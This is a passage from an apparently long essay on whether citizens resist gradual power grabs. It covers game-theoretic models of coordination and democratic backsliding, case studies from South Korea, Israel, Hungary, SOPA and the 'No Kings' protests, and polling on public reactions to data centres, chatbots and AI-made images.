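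The evidence therefore only partly supports the premise that small steps escape notice. Most people recognise the danger when they are clearly told about a step that threatens elections, and their alarm doesn't obviously fade as more steps follow. The evidence is much weaker for steps that nobody points out, that don't concern elections, or that come with a reassuring explanation.

The steps in the Apex scenario have all three features. No step changes how anyone votes, and citizens who ask their AI advisers about the steps are more likely to get a reassuring explanation than a warning.

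## Why does a clear moment help people act together?

People can notice a threat, care about it and still do nothing, because acting makes sense for each of them only if enough others act too. A lone protester risks her job or her freedom and changes nothing. Some of the Turkish democrats who feared the 2010 amendments had this problem. A coup or a declaration of martial law makes the problem easier to solve, because everyone hears about it at about the same time and knows that everyone else has heard.

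Olson's farmers have a different problem, because each does better by keeping his money whatever the others do. In a coordination problem, people want to do what the others do. Drivers will keep left if others do, so they only need to know which side the others will choose. Resistance to a government usually involves both problems. A clear moment can help people coordinate, but some may still stay at home and let others take the risks.

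### Weingast's game

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Its game has a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler decides whether to violate the citizens' rights. The two groups then decide, at the same time, whether to accept the violation or challenge it. The ruler needs the support of at least one group to stay in power, so a challenge succeeds only if both groups join it.

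For example, suppose each group has rights and property worth 10, and the ruler values holding office at 5. A successful violation transfers 4 from each group to the ruler, and a group that challenges him loses 1.

| What the groups do after a violation | A gets | B gets | Ruler gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept it | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Only A challenges | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Only B challenges | 6 | 5 | 13 |
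| Both challenge | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The game has two equilibria, outcomes in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. In the first, each group expects the other to accept violations. A group that challenged the ruler alone would get a payoff of 5 instead of 6, so neither does, and the ruler violates their rights with impunity. In the second, each group expects the other to challenge a violation. A group would then get 9 by joining in and 6 by accepting, so both would challenge. The ruler knows this and respects their rights, because he gets 5 if he does and 0 if he doesn't.

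The citizens have the same values and face the same ruler in both equilibria, and only their expectations of each other differ. We therefore couldn't predict the outcome by surveying how much people care about their rights. Weingast concludes that a stable democracy has to be self-enforcing, meaning that officials respect the limits on their power out of self-interest.

Group A does better by challenging if it thinks the chance that B will join is above one in four. If the government increases the harm to challengers from 1 to 3, for example by arresting protesters, A needs to think the chance is above three in four. Repression can therefore stop people from acting even if it changes nobody's opinion of the government.

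Rulers can also treat the two groups differently. Suppose the ruler takes 4 from group B and gives 1 of it to group A. A ends up with 11 if it accepts this and at most 9 if it challenges the ruler, so B has to resist alone and fails. Weingast argues that citizens find it difficult to resolve such asymmetries on their own. A has a reason to defend B only if it expects to be the next victim or to need B's help later.

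### Agreeing on where the line is

Clayton draws two conditions from Weingast's game. Citizens have to agree on which rights are fundamental and on when someone has violated them. She cites research by Carey and colleagues that found substantial agreement among Americans on several important democratic principles, but much less between the parties on when and where politicians were violating them. People who all say they value fair elections may therefore fail to act together when an election law changes.

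A bright line helps with the second condition. It is a limit so clear that when someone crosses it, people agree that it has been crossed and know that others agree. One example is a two-term limit for presidents, since anyone can count terms. A rule that no president may become "too powerful" doesn't qualify, even if everybody supports it, because each citizen has to judge when the president has reached that point and then guess how others have judged it.

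The line can be useful even if it isn't in the best place. A limit of three terms would coordinate people as well as a limit of two, as long as everyone knew about it. Weingast applies his framework to England's Glorious Revolution, after which the Bill of Rights of 1689 listed specific things a monarch could not do, such as levying taxes without Parliament's consent. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) extend the reasoning to law in general. If ordinary people do the punishing, they need a shared way to classify which acts deserve punishment.

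One weakness of bright lines is that a ruler who knows where they are can stop just short of them, or get what he wants another way. South Korea's president crossed one when he declared martial law in December 2024, but a government that weakens its opponents through tax audits and court appointments may never cross one.

### A hundred citizens and ten steps

Whether a threat arrives in pieces can greatly affect whether people stop it. Imagine a government that takes power in ten steps in a country of a hundred citizens. The first step is too much for ten people, the second is too much for another ten, and so on. Sixty people must act at once to stop the government.

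If anger lasts for only one step, ten people protest at each step. By the tenth step every citizen has protested once, but never more than ten at the same time, so resistance never succeeds. If anger persists, the number of protesters grows by ten with each step and reaches sixty at the sixth. Sixty people are enough, but they are too late if the government made itself impossible to remove after step five. If all ten steps come at once, they exceed everyone's limit on the same day and all hundred people protest.

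Anger could also fade slowly, which gives two further cases between these extremes.

| How the steps arrive and how long anger lasts | Largest number acting together | Sixty reached |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, anger lasts one step | 10 | never |
| One at a time, a fifth of angry people calm down between steps | about 45 | never |
| One at a time, a tenth of angry people calm down between steps | about 65 | at step nine |
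| One at a time, anger persists | 100 | at step six |
| All at once | 100 | immediately |

The result depends on whether anger accumulates and on where the point of no return lies. If removal were possible until step seven, a public with persistent anger would win in time. Such a public would win at step five if fifty people were enough. Small steps therefore don't guarantee that a government will succeed, and predicting the outcome requires evidence on both questions. In Yeung's experiment, similar numbers of people had turned against the governor by the end, whatever the order of his actions. This fits persistent anger better than anger that lasts only one step.

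In one respect, the example makes gradual resistance look easier than it is, because the citizens act as soon as something exceeds their limit. In Weingast's game, they would also need to expect enough others to join. At step six, sixty people are angry, but fifty of them became angry over earlier steps, and none of the sixty can tell from the sixth step how many others are angry. If all ten steps come at once, nobody has to wonder whether others are angry too. An opinion poll or a large protest after step four could reveal some of this hidden anger.

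The case of a sudden seizure is also too optimistic because it assumes that people can respond before the ten measures take effect. A government with the full support of the army may make its takeover irreversible on the first morning. In Chile in 1973, hardly anyone came out to defend Allende, even though the coup was a perfectly clear moment.

### Three models of gradual backsliding

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of why gradual steps might succeed. Three of these models make quite different assumptions about what citizens know. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) restates all three in a common notation, and was co-written by at least one author of each.

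#### Citizens who see what is happening

In the model by Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, an incumbent can take a series of steps that make him harder to remove. The variable φ is the probability that he stays in office after voters have withdrawn their support. It starts at zero and changes over time according to

φₜ = (1 − ρₜ) φₜ₋₁ + ρₜ ψₜ

where ρ is 1 if he subverts democracy in that period and 0 if he doesn't, and ψ is a random number that is never lower than the previous value of φ. In other words, φ stays the same when he does nothing, and it can rise but never fall when he takes another step. If three steps raised it to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, voters who turned against him would succeed with a probability of 70% after the first step, 40% after the second and only 10% after the third. The point of no return in this model is a slope rather than a cliff.

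Luo and Przeworski describe two routes to backsliding, and citizens are not deceived in either, though Clayton reads their model as one in which citizens realise too late that the incumbent is an autocrat. In the first, which they call populism, citizens "knowingly consent" because they find the incumbent highly appealing. They expect any challenger to be worse, so they place little value on being able to replace him. In the second, polarization, citizens oppose the incumbent however unattractive his challenger is, and he can stay in office only by subverting democracy. Democracy is safe when citizens find the opposing politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive, and even then they must let a more appealing incumbent gain some security in office.

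If this model is right, a clear moment would add little on the populist route, because citizens already understand what they are giving up. It might matter more under polarization, where voters want to remove the incumbent but each step reduces their chance of doing so.

#### Citizens who can't tell what the incumbent wants

Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, assume that citizens see a reform but don't know why the incumbent wants it. The incumbent may be an ideologue, who needs more authority to carry out an ambitious policy, or a closet autocrat, who wants power for its own sake. Citizens want some policy change, but they would suffer if the reform gave an autocrat more power.

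They keep the incumbent if his reform is no larger than a certain threshold. If both types of incumbent propose the same reform, the payoffs that Grillo and colleagues give imply the following condition:

ρ ≤ 2β / (1 + α)

Here ρ is the size of the reform, β is how much policy change citizens want, and α is the probability that the incumbent is a closet autocrat. If β is 0.3 and citizens think there is a 10% chance that he is an autocrat, they tolerate a reform of up to about 0.55. If they think the chance is 90%, they still tolerate up to about 0.32. So people who want change may knowingly take a considerable risk to get it, and some will regret it.

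A closet autocrat can hide by proposing the same reform an ideologue would, the largest one that citizens will accept. Citizens then learn nothing about his intentions from the reform. Poland's Law and Justice party, for instance, presented its court reforms as a way to remove the lingering influence of the communist regime. A voter who agreed with that aim had no easy way to know whether the party would stop there.

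Citizens could protect themselves by setting a limit so strict that only an autocrat would exceed it. But the limit would also stop an honest government from carrying out the policy citizens prefer, which gives people who have waited years for change a reason to oppose such bright lines.

#### Citizens who expected worse

*Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, by Grillo and Prato, assumes that people judge a politician partly by comparing what he does with what they expected. Citizens in the model see the incumbent challenge a democratic norm but don't know how extreme he is or how far he will go, so they become afraid. If he then partly backs down, they feel relieved, and this relief can raise his support even though most of them dislike what he did.

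Suppose the incumbent's full plan would cause damage of 1, citizens expect damage of 0.8, and he retreats partway, leaving damage of 0.35. The damage is then 0.45 less than they expected. If they weigh that relief as heavily as the damage itself, they end up viewing him more favourably than before he acted, because 0.45 is greater than 0.35.

Some incumbents adopt this strategy if

η ≥ δ / (2 − δ)

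where η is the weight people give to relief and disappointment, and δ is the damage that remains after a partial retreat. When δ is 0.35, η has to be at least about 0.21. When δ is 0.8, it has to be at least 0.67. The strategy also depends on citizens being unsure what the incumbent wants, which Grillo and Prato think is more common where parties have weak programmes.

Under this mechanism, an incumbent gains by starting with something severe, whereas the closet autocrat in the model by Chiopris and colleagues has to start modestly. Yeung's experiment seems to count against the idea of lowered expectations, because people removed the governor sooner when he began with his worst action. But that governor never withdrew anything, so the experiment didn't test the retreat that produces the relief. Grillo and Prato's model also doesn't imply that voters forgive everything. In an earlier draft,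 *Preferences and Democratic Backsliding* (2019), they wrote that voters punish serious and sudden blows to democracy, but that elections don't protect against gradual ones.

None of the three models contains a coordination problem. Chiopris and colleagues, like Luo and Przeworski, treat the electorate as one actor, and each citizen in Grillo and Prato's model can decide whether to support the incumbent without knowing what others will do. The models therefore show that small steps could succeed even if people had no trouble acting together. Weingast's game shows that people could fail to act together even if they understood every step. A public that faces both difficulties would be worse off than any one of these models suggests.

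### Can somebody else declare the line crossed?

Organisations, as well as events, can signal when to act. A court can rule that a government has broken the constitution, a party can call its supporters onto the streets, and a union can set the date of a strike. In Weingast's game, the signal can come from any source, as long as both groups receive it and expect each other to act on it. The White House dismissed the Watergate break-in as a "third-rate burglary", but reporters, courts and Congress turned it into a reason to remove a president. If organisations can do this regularly, people can act together against a gradual threat without waiting for a dramatic event.

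People have to believe the warning, however. Grillo and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Miller in which citizens can't observe subversion themselves. The opposition receives some evidence of it and can call on citizens to mobilize, but it has a motive to raise false alarms because it takes office if they overthrow the incumbent. Citizens respond more readily if they think the opposition's evidence is good and that the opposition raises the alarm only when it has such evidence. In the model, a public too eager to defend democracy can make it less stable, because the opposition is then tempted to raise false alarms, and an incumbent who expects accusations whatever he does has less reason to avoid subversion.

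Even a neutral watchdog may not avoid this problem. The University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* describes a model by Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo in which citizens rely on an oversight body, such as a newspaper or court, but suspect that it may be malicious and would criticise the government whatever the facts. An honest body that wants people to believe it will wait for strong evidence, but this caution makes any criticism citizens hear more likely to come from a malicious body. Suppose one watchdog in ten is malicious and always criticises. If honest watchdogs criticise half of the suspicious acts they find, about 18% of all criticism comes from malicious ones. If honest watchdogs criticise only 5%, the share rises to about 69%.

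The same model has a much better equilibrium, in which citizens remove any incumbent whom the watchdog criticises. Incumbents who gain nothing from subversion then avoid anything that looks suspicious, so citizens don't need to know whether the watchdog is honest. As in Weingast's game, the same institutions can work well or badly depending on what people expect. In Thailand in 2001, Thaksin Shinawatra called an anti-corruption body's case against him a fuss over an honest mistake, and he stayed in power. In South Africa, an official watchdog's report on corruption under President Zuma led to court action and eventually to impeachment proceedings.

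Citizens may believe a court's warning and still not act on it. On Luo and Przeworski's populist route, citizens already know that the government has crossed a line, and have accepted it, before a court says so. In the model by Chiopris and colleagues, a court can find a reform unlawful, but it can't tell citizens whether they are dealing with an ideologue or an autocrat unless it has evidence about the government's plans. Such a court would help more by blocking the reform than by warning people about it.

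Blocking a measure can have side effects too. In August 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, obtained a five-week suspension of Parliament shortly before the deadline for leaving the European Union. In one poll, 46% opposed the suspension and 30% supported it. Johnson's net approval fell from −7% in late July to −18% in mid-September. The Supreme Court then ruled the suspension unlawful, and Johnson said he would respect the verdict. By the end of October his net approval had risen to +2%, and his party won the general election in December.

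The court protected Parliament, but voters didn't treat its ruling as a lasting reason to oppose Johnson. Grillo and Prato attribute the recovery to relief, and their condition implies that strong courts make this strategy easier, because a retreat leaves less damage for people to resent. A single case can't establish this, and the new withdrawal agreement Johnson reached with the EU in October could explain much of the recovery.

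Organisations may also disagree about whether a line has been crossed. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard (2021) concludes from sixteen cases that incremental abuses "divide and disorient oppositions". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly finds that people who want to defend democracy often disagree about whether a threat exists, especially when a government uses seemingly legal means. If opposition leaders can't agree, their supporters will hear conflicting signals.

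Some institutions have their own reasons to stay silent. In a 2023 model by Howell and colleagues, which Grillo and colleagues also review, a legislature or court lets the executive gain authority because it may want him to use that authority in a future emergency. Each expansion makes the next one easier. Oversight Council members in the Apex scenario fear that China will overtake the United States, which would give them a similar reason to go along with the executives.

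Political parties can sometimes restrain each other without the public's help. Helmke and colleagues (2022) model two parties that alternate in government and could each tilt elections in their own favour. Both hold back because the first abuse would start a permanent cycle of retaliation. As Grillo and colleagues explain, this works only if neither party can tilt elections very much and both can do so to a similar degree. A party that could use advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage would have much less to fear from retaliation, and its opponents would again need the public's help to restrain it.

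## When have people mobilized against abstract threats to freedom?

The formal models explain how a public could fail to resist a gradual loss of freedom, but not how often real publics fail to. The last premise of the pessimistic argument is that nothing makes up for the lack of an identifiable victim or a clear moment to react. Large protests over courts, laws and presidential power count against that premise, so it matters why people joined them.

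Five recent cases range from a takeover that lasted one night to a government that weakened democracy for sixteen years. They can be compared by whether there was a victim, a named culprit, an event with a clear date, an organisation ready to act, and a realistic way for people to win.

### Six hours in Seoul

At 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, giving his government powers to ban parties, prevent protests and control the media. Crowds began gathering at the National Assembly almost at once (Rising and Kim, 2024, *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*). The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his drive to the building and asked people to come and help legislators get inside.

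The crowd had an unusually clear task. South Korea's parliament can end martial law by a vote, so people only had to delay the soldiers until enough legislators reached the chamber. The Asia Business Daily's *'We Were Different'* puts the crowd at about 4,000 and the troops sent to the Assembly at about 280. Just 155 minutes after Yoon declared martial law, legislators voted 190 to 0 to lift it, and he gave in before dawn. In Olson's terms, *p* was far higher than in an ordinary protest, because a few thousand people at the entrances to one building could affect the result.

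The soldiers could still have won. South Korea's Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, credited the quick vote both to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively (*Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, The Asia Business Daily). Lee said afterwards that slightly faster arrests could have changed the outcome. The night is therefore strong evidence that Koreans recognised a seizure of power within minutes, but weaker evidence that a crowd of that size can stop an army.

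Koreans also had experience to draw on. Prospect's *How ordinary people stopped a coup in South Korea* (2025) attributes their reaction to the country's bloody history, which includes martial law under a military dictatorship in 1980. Civic groups held a rally the next evening, which The Korea Times (2024) likened to the 2016 candlelight protests that led to another president's impeachment. Parliament impeached Yoon on 14 December, a week after most of his party blocked a first attempt by staying away from the vote.

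The public reacted much less strongly to the preparations. Yoon had given senior military and security posts to men from his old high school, and in September 2024 opposition politicians warned publicly that he was preparing martial law. His office called the claim groundless, and a leader of his party called it scare tactics. Thousands of people rushed to the Assembly only after he declared martial law.

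### Two fights over legislation

In January 2012, people protested against two American copyright bills, although the threat involved no military force and the issue had long drawn little attention. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House of Representatives and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate would have given prosecutors and copyright holders new tools against websites they suspected of piracy, and opponents feared censorship. *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) follows the debate through 9,757 online stories, beginning with a forerunner of the bills in September 2010.

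For more than a year, only a few committed people and organisations took part in the debate. Technology websites criticised the first bill on the day it became public, and within about a week 87 internet engineers wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee, warning that it could fragment the internet's address system. Traditional media mostly ignored the bill. The committee approved it that November, but Senator Ron Wyden placed a hold on it, a procedure that lets one senator delay a vote. He did the same to PIPA in May 2011. Without these holds, the bills might have become law before most people had heard of them.

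Wikipedia and many other sites went dark on 18 January 2012, six days before a scheduled Senate vote. The campaign group Fight for the Future counted about 75,000 sites, according to CBS News' *SOPA and PIPA Internet blackout aftermath, staggering numbers*, while Rashid (2012), in *SOPA, PIPA Protest Boosted Awareness, Forced Congress to Shift Support*, put the number at about 7,000. Wikipedia reported that 8 million American visitors used its page to look up their representatives. Not all of them will have contacted those representatives, but Benkler and colleagues write that several million people phoned or emailed Congress that day.

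Politicians changed their positions quickly. By Fight for the Future's count, the number of senators opposed to PIPA rose from five at the start of January to at least 36, including several former co-sponsors (Intellectual Property Watch, 2012). Two days after the blackout, the leaders responsible for the bills postponed both, and neither became law.

Nobody had yet suffered under SOPA, so the campaign had no victim to show. Instead, the blackout let millions of people experience a small version of the loss on the same day. It also made taking part very easy, since a phone call takes a few minutes.

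Google and other technology companies also had commercial reasons to oppose the bills, so the protest was not purely a public defence of free speech. These companies were the kind of small group that Olson expected to organise well, and they could also reach an enormous audience. Google's petition attracted more than 7 million people, according to MPR News' *Senate leader Reid postpones vote on anti-piracy bill* (2012). Benkler and colleagues doubt that the result will generalise, because the subject interested people with technical skills and the protesters only had to block one bill in a system with many opportunities to do so.

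Israel's judicial overhaul was even more abstract. In January 2023 Justice Minister Yariv Levin presented a plan to reduce the Supreme Court's powers, and protests began that month. Part of the plan removed the court's power to overturn government decisions it considered extremely unreasonable. The Journal (2024) notes that courts had cited this standard in only a handful of decisions, so few protesters can have depended on it personally. Opponents argued that without the standard, the government could make corrupt or unsuitable appointments.

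The Irish Times (2024) describes the protests as the biggest in Israel's history, with hundreds of thousands in the streets, while The Journal reports tens of thousands each week. Both may be right, since attendance varied over nine months. Thousands of military reservists, including many pilots and intelligence officers, also threatened to stop volunteering for service. Their threat gave the movement leverage that marching alone would not have, because the air force can't quickly replace its pilots.

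The government still passed the law on 24 July 2023. Protests ended when the war with Hamas began in October, and on 1 January 2024 the Supreme Court struck the law down by 8 votes to 7, as DW reported in *Israel's top court rejects key part of Netanyahu's reforms* (2024). The protesters deserve little credit for a ruling that depended on one judge's vote. They more plausibly slowed the rest of the plan, since no other major part had become law, although the coalition's internal difficulties may also have contributed.

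### Opposing a leader already in power

The American "No Kings" protests opposed what their organisers called an unprecedented expansion of President Trump's power, rather than a specific bill. The organisers were a coalition led mainly by the progressive groups Indivisible and 50501. The first protest took place on 14 June 2025, almost five months after Trump returned to office. Mahomet Daily's *Millions March Nationwide in Third 'No Kings' Protests* (2026) gives estimates of 5 million people that day, 7 million on 18 October and at least 8 million on 28 March 2026. The last figure comes from the organisers, who have an incentive to report a high number. If it is accurate, a little over 2% of Americans took part.

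It is hard to know how many protesters came because of the expansion of power rather than other grievances. In March 2026 people carried signs about deportations, health care costs and the Epstein files, and many opposed the war in Iran, according to the Northern Kentucky Tribune's *No Kings rallies roll out across U.S* (2026). Organisers originally scheduled that protest in response to the killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti, according to Wikipedia's *March 2026 No Kings protests*. The largest of the three protests therefore had identified victims. But Good and Pretti died in January 2026, so their deaths can't explain why millions had already protested twice in 2025.

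The name "No Kings" united these complaints under an objection to one man's power. A coalition like this can become very large because its members don't have to agree on which harm matters most, but no single government decision would satisfy them. The protests did not remove Trump, and a speaker near Washington in March 2026 urged the crowd to vote in that year's midterm elections.

Hungarians needed far longer to remove Viktor Orbán. He took office in 2010, rewrote the constitution and gained control over institutions such as the courts. Hungarians protested at various times, but he won three more elections. On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated him by 53% of the vote to 38%, according to the nearly complete count in Gizińska's *Elections in Hungary* (2026). Turnout was a record 79.5%, according to preliminary results in PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian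 parliamentary elections* (2026).

Magyar had belonged to Orbán's party, Fidesz, until he broke with it in 2024 during a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. He then built up a party that had barely existed two years before the election. The economy was also stagnant (Central European Times, *Hungary's political earthquake*, 2026). We can't infer from the election result how many Hungarians wanted their institutions back and how many wanted higher wages.

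The result supports the pessimistic view that publics react slowly, since Hungarians lived for sixteen years under a government that kept adding to its power. But it counts against the claim that a late response must fail, because Orbán lost even though he had made himself harder to remove. Tisza won 138 of 199 seats, enough to amend the constitution that Orbán had rewritten. Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) points out that Orbán had used the same kind of majority himself.

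### The five cases side by side

| | SOPA and PIPA | Israel | South Korea | No Kings | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the threat | First bill, September 2010 | Plan for the courts, January 2023 | Declaration, 3 December 2024 | Trump's return to office, January 2025 | Orbán's return to office, 2010 |
| Time to main response | 16 months | Protests the same month | Less than an hour | Almost 5 months | 16 years |
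| Turnout | Several million calls and emails | Hundreds of thousands at the peak | About 4,000 at the Assembly | 5, 7 and 8 million (estimates) | 79.5% of voters |
| Victim | None | None | None at first, though legislators risked arrest | Several by 2026 | Children in the pardon scandal, indirectly |
| Culprit | Film and music industries | Netanyahu and Levin | Yoon | Trump | Orbán |
| Datable event | Scheduled Senate vote | Votes in parliament | Television address | Dates the organisers chose | Election day |
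| Organisation | Campaign groups and websites | Protest movement and reservists | Opposition party and civic groups | Indivisible, 50501 and others | Tisza, from 2024 |
| Means of winning | Persuade Congress to drop the bills | Deter the coalition, or win in court | Let parliament vote | No single demand; later elections | Win an election |
| Outcome | Both bills failed | One major part passed; court struck it down | Decree lifted in six hours | Trump still in office | Government replaced |

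Every case eventually involved an organisation, though not always one that existed when the threat began. The clearest difference between the cases is that people reacted fastest, and got what they wanted most completely, where a vote in parliament could settle the matter at once. Five cases are too few to tell whether the possibility of a vote explains this or other differences do, such as how obvious the threat was.

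### What took the place of a victim

A scheduled vote can partly substitute for a dramatic event, because it gives opponents a deadline and a result that shows whether they have won. The organisers of the blackout could tell people to call that day because the Senate planned to vote the following week. In Israel, each stage of the legislation gave protesters another date. A vote on a bill is less clear than a bright line, since people may disagree about whether the bill is dangerous, but they at least know that everyone else is looking at the same bill.

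The arrival of a new rival whom many people found acceptable explains Hungary's 2026 result better than the presence of a well-known leader to blame. Four of the five cases had such a leader, but Hungarians had the same one for sixteen years and re-elected him in 2014, 2018 and 2022 before removing him in 2026. The importance of an acceptable rival fits the model by Luo and Przeworski, in which citizens put up with an incumbent if they expect any replacement to be worse.

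Warnings from people outside the opposition also helped. Engineers warning about the internet's address system or pilots warning about the courts have less to gain from a false alarm than an opposition party does. The reservists also offered to give up something that mattered to them, which made their warning more credible. Technology companies are a less convincing example, because they expected the copyright bills to harm their business.

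The reservists, like the South Korean soldiers who held back, mattered because their governments needed them. A government that relied on automated weapons and surveillance would have fewer people whose reluctance could stop it. A company that controlled the main channels of communication would have no reason to give its opponents the publicity that Wikipedia and Google gave the campaign against SOPA. So if AI were used to concentrate power, some of what took the place of a victim in these cases might be missing, even if the public were just as willing to resist.

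Economic grievances can bring in people who have little interest in constitutional law. A Hungarian who didn't care how the government appointed judges could still vote against it over the economy, and some of the No Kings protesters were angry about health care costs. This works only if the people gaining power manage the economy badly, or at least get blamed for its problems. That may not happen in the Apex scenario, where the economy triples.

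### Reacting to a law or to its effects

The protesters in Israel and those who opposed SOPA mobilized against proposed legal changes before the changes could affect them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that publics respond only to harm they can already see. Like most participants in Clayton's study, the protesters recognised the danger in a measure that nobody had yet abused.

Reacting before a change takes effect has a practical advantage, because opponents only have to block it. The campaign against SOPA needed enough worried senators, but it didn't need to pass its own bill or win a majority of seats. Hungarians who waited for the effects of Orbán's changes had to defeat him under rules he helped write, and then needed two-thirds of parliament to undo his constitution. A public that waits has more evidence and more angry people, but it usually needs a bigger victory.

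The No Kings protests fall in between, because their organisers objected to the growth of presidential power in general, while many of the protesters objected to what the president had done with it. Yoon's decree was a legal change, but soldiers arrived by helicopter within the hour, so people didn't have to imagine its effects.

Both of the early reactions also depended on a published text. Engineers could read the copyright bill and explain what it would do to the internet, and Israeli lawyers could do the same with the proposed changes to the courts. South Korea's opposition had correctly inferred Yoon's intentions from his appointments, but it had no document that proved them.

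### Protests leave records and silences don't

These cases show that a threat without a victim can mobilize people, which refutes the strongest version of the pessimistic argument. But we can learn very little from them about how often this happens, because people remember SOPA for the millions who took part, while a law that passed without protest rarely gets a study of its own. We would see the same five well-known protests whether there had been ten dangerous measures or a thousand.

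American copyright law shows how the choice of cases can affect conclusions about whether people defend their freedom. Benkler and colleagues describe how the copyright industries won a series of laws before SOPA, including one in 2008 that expanded criminal enforcement and another that year that made colleges act against piracy on their networks. Neither provoked anything like the SOPA blackout. Someone who studied only SOPA would conclude that internet users defend their freedom vigorously, while someone who studied the whole series might call SOPA an exception. But the laws that passed quietly were narrower, and many people may not have objected to them, so the lack of protest doesn't always count as a failure to respond.

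Datasets of protests can't solve this on their own, because they record how large protests were and what people demanded but leave out measures that nobody protested against. Researchers would need to start with a list of measures, such as every bill to weaken a country's highest court over twenty years, and then check how many met with protest, how soon the protests came and whether they worked. They would have to draw up the list without looking at what happened afterwards, or the famous cases would dominate it again.

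Comparative studies of backsliding tend to have the opposite bias. Haggard based the conclusion that small abuses divide oppositions on sixteen cases, all countries where democracy had weakened. A country where early protest made the government give up its plans may never count as a case of backsliding, so these studies will make resistance look less effective than it is. Nobody knows how strong either bias is, so averaging the two kinds of study wouldn't help.

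The absence of protest can even be a sign of a strong public. In Weingast's game, nobody protests either when the ruler fears resistance or when he has no reason to fear it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to know which measures governments dropped for fear of the reaction, and governments seldom publish that.

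## What has the public reacted to in AI so far?

A few AI companies are building data centres near people's homes, offering chatbots to their children and gaining influence over their governments. Comparing public reactions to these developments has an advantage over the comparison between Israel's courts and Hungary's elections, because the country, the period and the companies are mostly the same. The evidence is largely American and comes from 2025 and 2026.

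### Data centres

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, have met broad local opposition. In an October 2026 poll of 2,545 adults, 72% opposed a new data centre in their own community, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Data centres also feature prominently in major 2026 midterm races (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

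How many people say they oppose a local data centre depends partly on the answers a pollster offers. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, a June 2026 poll in which nearly everyone took a side, found 67% opposed to one in their area. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had found only 49% opposed in February and March, with 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Opposition may have grown in between, but some of the opponents in the later polls probably had no strong view.

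People worry especially about their electricity bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 12% would support a data centre that raised monthly energy prices by $50. In the same poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, compared with 21% who named job loss. So people usually react to a local cost, but often one they only expect, since they object to data centres that haven't been built yet.

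Olson's condition for collective action explains much of the public reaction to data centres without reference to psychological distance, because each resident has a visible stake and a reasonable chance of making a difference. Fifty dollars a month is $600 a year, which a household can easily compare with the effort of attending a meeting. If a town council decides whether to allow a data centre, a few hundred objectors may be enough to change the result.

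But local drawbacks can't fully explain the opposition. In the October poll, 72% opposed a new data centre in their own community, and 66% opposed new ones anywhere in the country. Fox News found that 68% of voters who described AI as innovative favoured having data centres nearby, about twice the figure for voters overall. Some people's answers about data centres may reflect their views of AI or the companies behind it.

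Talking Points Memo's *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* suggested in November 2025 that hostility to AI may be partly "anti-oligarchic", meaning that people resent a few extremely rich men making the decisions. If so, some opposition to data centres is already a reaction to concentrated power. This is a commentator's guess, but a poll could test it by asking opponents of data centres for their main reason and listing the owners' power as an option.

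Official action is harder to interpret than public opinion. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, which can delay a data centre as effectively as a protest can. But a grid short of power would need such a pause even if no resident had complained, so the pause is weak evidence of public pressure.

### Teenagers and chatbots

Legislation on chatbots followed the deaths of named teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot, and his mother then campaigned for safeguards. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, later sued OpenAI over his death. California then passed a law in October 2025 that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

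*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked at how often people searched online for "AI regulation". Searches stayed close to zero while leading scientists and executives warned of human extinction, an open letter called for a pause in development and governments held a summit on AI safety. They rose in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicides. This fits the idea that a named victim can help people notice a problem, but the death of a child, the lawsuit against a famous company and the amount of coverage may have mattered as much as the name.

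Parents were already worried before those stories appeared. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 69% of parents worried about their child developing a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% worried about a friendship. The suicides may have drawn attention to a concern that many people already had.

### Fake intimate images

In the United States, the law against AI-made intimate images also followed harm to a named victim. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. She campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025 and makes it a crime to publish real or AI-made intimate images of people without their consent.

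The EU adopted its own ban on AI-made intimate images after a scandal with many victims, most of them unknown to the public. Travis M.'s *Study Report*, a survey analysis for the research group Clearer Thinking, mentions international investigations into the social network X, whose AI system Grok let users create sexual images of real people. The EU ban applies from 2 December 2026. This case suggests that a law needs victims whom people can recognise as wronged, but that they don't have to be famous.

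Laws of this kind are also unusually easy to pass, because hardly anyone wants to defend fake nude pictures of schoolgirls. A law that limited the power of the largest AI companies would face much richer opponents. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that political groups with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic have spent over $55 million on the 2026 elections, supporting candidates of both parties. The faster response to fake images doesn't prove that the public cares less about the power of AI companies.

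### Most people agree that the companies have too much power

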